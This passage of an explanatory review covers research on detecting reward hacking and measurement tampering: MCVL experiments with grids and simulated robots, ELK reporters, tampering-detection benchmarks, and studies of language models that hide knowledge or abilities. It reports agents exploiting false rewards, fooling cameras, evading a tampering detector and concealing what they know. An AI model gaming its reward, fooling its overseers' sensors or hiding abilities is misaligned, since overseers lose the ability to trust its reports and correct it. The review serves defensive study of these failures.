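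In June 2026, Opryshko and colleagues turned a related idea into a practical training method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL). An MCVL agent has a learned reward model, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function, which estimates the rewards that will follow. When the reward in a new experience is close to the prediction, the agent learns from the experience as usual. Otherwise, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.

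The program then simulates how each copy would behave and scores the result with the agent's current reward model, M, and value function, Q:

M(s₀, a₀) + γM(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹M(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ).

If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the program discards the experience and restarts the attempt. Otherwise, the agent learns from it.

One test of MCVL uses a grid where the agent should push a box upwards. One cell gives a false reward of 5, but pressing it repeatedly pushes the box down. A copy of the agent trained on that reward learns to keep pressing the cell, and the current reward model gives this behaviour a low score. In another version of the grid, the agent can collect the extra 5 and still push the box up, and MCVL lets it learn from the reward.

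Simpler rules did worse. An agent that discarded every surprising reward also lost useful experiences and didn't learn the best policy. Comparing the agent before and after a single training update didn't reliably prevent reward hacking, because one update barely changes what an agent does, and by the time its behaviour has changed, the reward model and value function already favour the hack. In most of the grid tests, the copies trained for 5,000 steps.

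Opryshko and colleagues prove that if no score is wrong by more than ε, MCVL rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. With a maximum error of 3 points, for example, it would catch any hack that lowered the true return by more than 6 points, but nothing guarantees that the error will be small.

### Three simulated robots

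Opryshko and colleagues also built three robot tasks in a physics simulator. In the first, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. They added a fault that mimics an overloaded motion sensor by giving the robot a bonus when it moves fast and hits the ground hard. The bonus grows with the force of contact. In a real robot, hard footfalls could make the motion sensor overestimate speed, and a reward based on speed would then encourage still harder footfalls.

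In the second, a running robot has a modelled optical sensor that measures speed from the movement of the ground below. The sensor overestimates speed when the robot runs fast with its front end too low, and the robot gets a larger bonus the lower its front end dips.

In the third, a robot arm has to reach a target that changes position between attempts. If the arm's tip stays in one small region for 15 steps, as though holding down a hidden button, the agent earns a one-time bonus of 50. Random movement almost never triggers the bonus, but the target occasionally appears inside the region, and the standard learner consistently discovered the button when it did.

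The researchers ran each method 10 times on these tasks and on four grid tasks. They compared MCVL with the standard learning algorithms and with agents trained on the true reward, which MCVL never received. The standard learners exploited the false rewards. In all seven tasks, MCVL's final performance, measured by the true reward, was comparable to that of the agents trained on it. MCVL's average was slightly lower on the running robot, but the difference was within the margin of error.

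With the extra training and simulation, learning took 1.8 times as long for the arm, 3 times as long for the walking robot and 4.2 times as long for the running robot, whose training time rose from 65 minutes to 272.

A simpler method did almost as well on the robots. The researchers trained a reward model on the starting data, stopped updating it, and let the agent learn from its predictions without testing any experiences. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including all three with robots. The robot results are good evidence for keeping a reward model that predates the tampering, but they provide little evidence on whether comparing two copies is worth the extra time.

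The clearest evidence for the comparison comes from a grid task in which a supervisor is sometimes absent. With the fixed reward model alone, nine of 10 runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward, while MCVL did as well as training on the true reward. In one run with the walking robot, the robot learned to exploit the fixed model's errors, and its predicted reward rose far above any achievable true reward while its real performance collapsed.

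MCVL needs starting data that contain no hacking. For the robots, the researchers could use random movements because these hardly ever triggered the faults. For the grids, they first trained the agents in versions without the false reward. In the box-pushing grid, 300 steps of this training were enough, but without any, MCVL did no better than the standard learner. At the factory bench, an arm moving at random might block the camera quite often, so engineers would have to check the starting data some other way.

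In the tomato-watering task, the bucket falsifies the agent's own observations, so a reward model that receives them will predict a high reward. MCVL worked here only because the researchers gave it a world model that tracked the real tomatoes. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where they physically are. A picture over the bench camera would cause the same problem, so the robot would need a world model that still represented the empty slot.

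For the three robots, the researchers ran the comparisons in the simulator, which always tracks the true state, so the agent did not have to learn a world model. They tested a learned world model only in the box-pushing grid, where it worked as well as the real one.

### The vault with corruptible cameras

An agent that is good at predicting what its camera will show may already have the information it needs to detect tampering. If a picture is placed over the lens, the agent's model has to take the picture into account to predict the camera's output correctly. The remaining problem is how to extract this information from the model.

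*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault that protects a diamond to explain the problem. One program predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another searches for actions that lead to videos people like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

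Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest training a *reporter*, an extra part of the predictor that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answers and hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

They describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own information into an answer. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. At the bench, the two would answer as follows:

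| True state of the slot | Video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part seated | Shows the part | Seated | Seated |
| Empty | Shows an empty slot | Empty | Empty |
| Empty | Shows an unnoticed picture of a part | Empty | Seated |

If the training examples come only from the first two rows, both reporters answer perfectly, so the scores are the same whichever one training has produced. If people also label some examples from the third row and get them wrong, training will favour the human simulator because it reproduces their mistakes.

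More sensors would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that would work even against a system capable of fooling every sensor. They think it would be dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the vault's own controller.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* looks at how a predictor arrives at its forecast of what cameras will show. If a diamond stays in its vault, several cameras will show it because it is there. If someone has tampered with the cameras, they will all show it because of the tampering. A program that could detect this difference in the predictor's internal calculations could identify tampering without relying on the predictor's answers to questions.

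### A test of tampering detectors

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) used language models to test methods for detecting false readings. The models read descriptions of situations and predicted the results of several yes/no measurements. In some situations, every measurement indicated success although the outcome was a failure.

Each of the four data sets has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted part, where they may be wrong. A detector has to tell real successes from false ones in the untrusted part without having the true answers for it.

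The first data set contains short computer programs that simulate a vault. A thief may remove the diamond, and other code may leave a decoy or change what the vault reports. The second contains stories about an AI system that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditors. In the third, each example contains a text, a list of conditions, and the changes a language model should make to the text for each condition it meets. The detector has to work out whether the text meets one specific condition, without seeing the revised version. The fourth contains computer functions that may pass all their tests but be wrong.

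Roger and colleagues score how well a model predicts whether all the measurements will be positive, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction:

| Data set | Measurements | Prediction score | Detecting false successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three properties of the vault | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Stories | Three audit checks | 0.91 | Three methods beat the simple ones |
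| Revised texts | Three properties of the revised text | 0.75 | Two methods beat the simple ones |
| Computer functions | Five to 10 tests | 0.80 | No method beat the simple ones |

The best detectors were still far from perfect on the stories. On the diamond data, Roger and colleagues say in one place that no method came close to a detector trained on the true answers, and in another that four methods did.

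The method that did best on the stories and revised texts learns from failed tampering. When measurements disagree, something may have interfered with one but not the others. The researchers train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on the language model's internal numbers to distinguish these cases from trusted ones. They then apply the probe to cases where all the measurements agree, hoping that successful tampering resembles failed tampering.

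This could suit a robot that learns by trial and error, because it would probably fool only one or two cameras many times before it learned to fool three at once, leaving a record of disagreements between them. The revised texts and computer functions contain no strong evidence of failed tampering, which may be why detectors did worse on them.

All four data sets are text, and nobody trained a system to avoid the detectors. Uesato and colleagues' agent learned to evade the tampering detector used to penalise it, which is a reason to expect lower scores under that pressure. In a post about the work, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers still call detecting measurement tampering probably the most important and tractable form of the problem. Unlike most hidden knowledge, tampering affects several measurements at once and can leave evidence when it fails.

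### Later work on hidden knowledge

More recent experiments mostly study language models that conceal something. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model to act on the user's gender but deny knowing it. The model's internal activity contained strong signals for the correct gender while it refused to answer. The published examples are the clearest, so they show that the information can be there but not how reliably anyone could extract it.

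Implanted secrets may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a proposal by Casademunt and colleagues to study censored language models instead, because these withhold real knowledge. It also describes how Ryd and colleagues trained models that hide their abilities, first on a weaker model's annotated examples and then on its rewards, and recovered almost all of the hidden performance. According to the paper, researchers had tested these methods only on models that were not built to resist them.

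*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a detector on *backdoors*, planted patterns that make an image classifier give a wrong answer. On a standard set of small images, its best version averaged 0.975 on a measure of how well a defence works, compared with 0.931 for the best of seven existing methods. Detecting a backdoor is similar to detecting a false success, because in both cases a normal-looking answer has an abnormal cause. However, a planted pattern is much simpler than the changes a robot arm could make to the scene in front of a camera.

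### Where the untouched information comes from

The impossibility result for corrupt rewards explains why none of these methods can work from suspect readings alone. Each assumes that tampering has left something untouched, and a robot at the bench could undermine each assumption in a different way:

| Method | What tampering must leave untouched | How the assumption could fail at the bench |
|---|---|---|
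| Decoupled feedback | A safe state, or a majority of the states that give feedback | A picture stays in front of the lens wherever the robot goes |
| Quantilisation | Most of the high-scoring options | There are more ways to fool the camera than to seat the part |
| Belief-based reward | Some observations that reveal real progress | The robot never observes whether the part was seated |
| MCVL | The starting data and the world model | The arm often blocks the camera before training begins |
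| Reporters and tampering detectors | Examples with correct labels | The people labelling the examples rely on the same camera |

An independent sensor or a technician's inspection could supply the missing information in several of these cases. For instance, a scale under the slot could detect progress that the camera missed, and inspected parts could provide clean starting data and correct labels.

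Engineers would also have to keep this information up to date. Opryshko and colleagues found that MCVL detected hacking less consistently when they increased the number of supervisors shown in a grid from one to 10, although this changed only how the grid looked. A factory that switched to a different part or changed its lighting might therefore need a new set of inspected examples, even if its robot had never tampered with anything.
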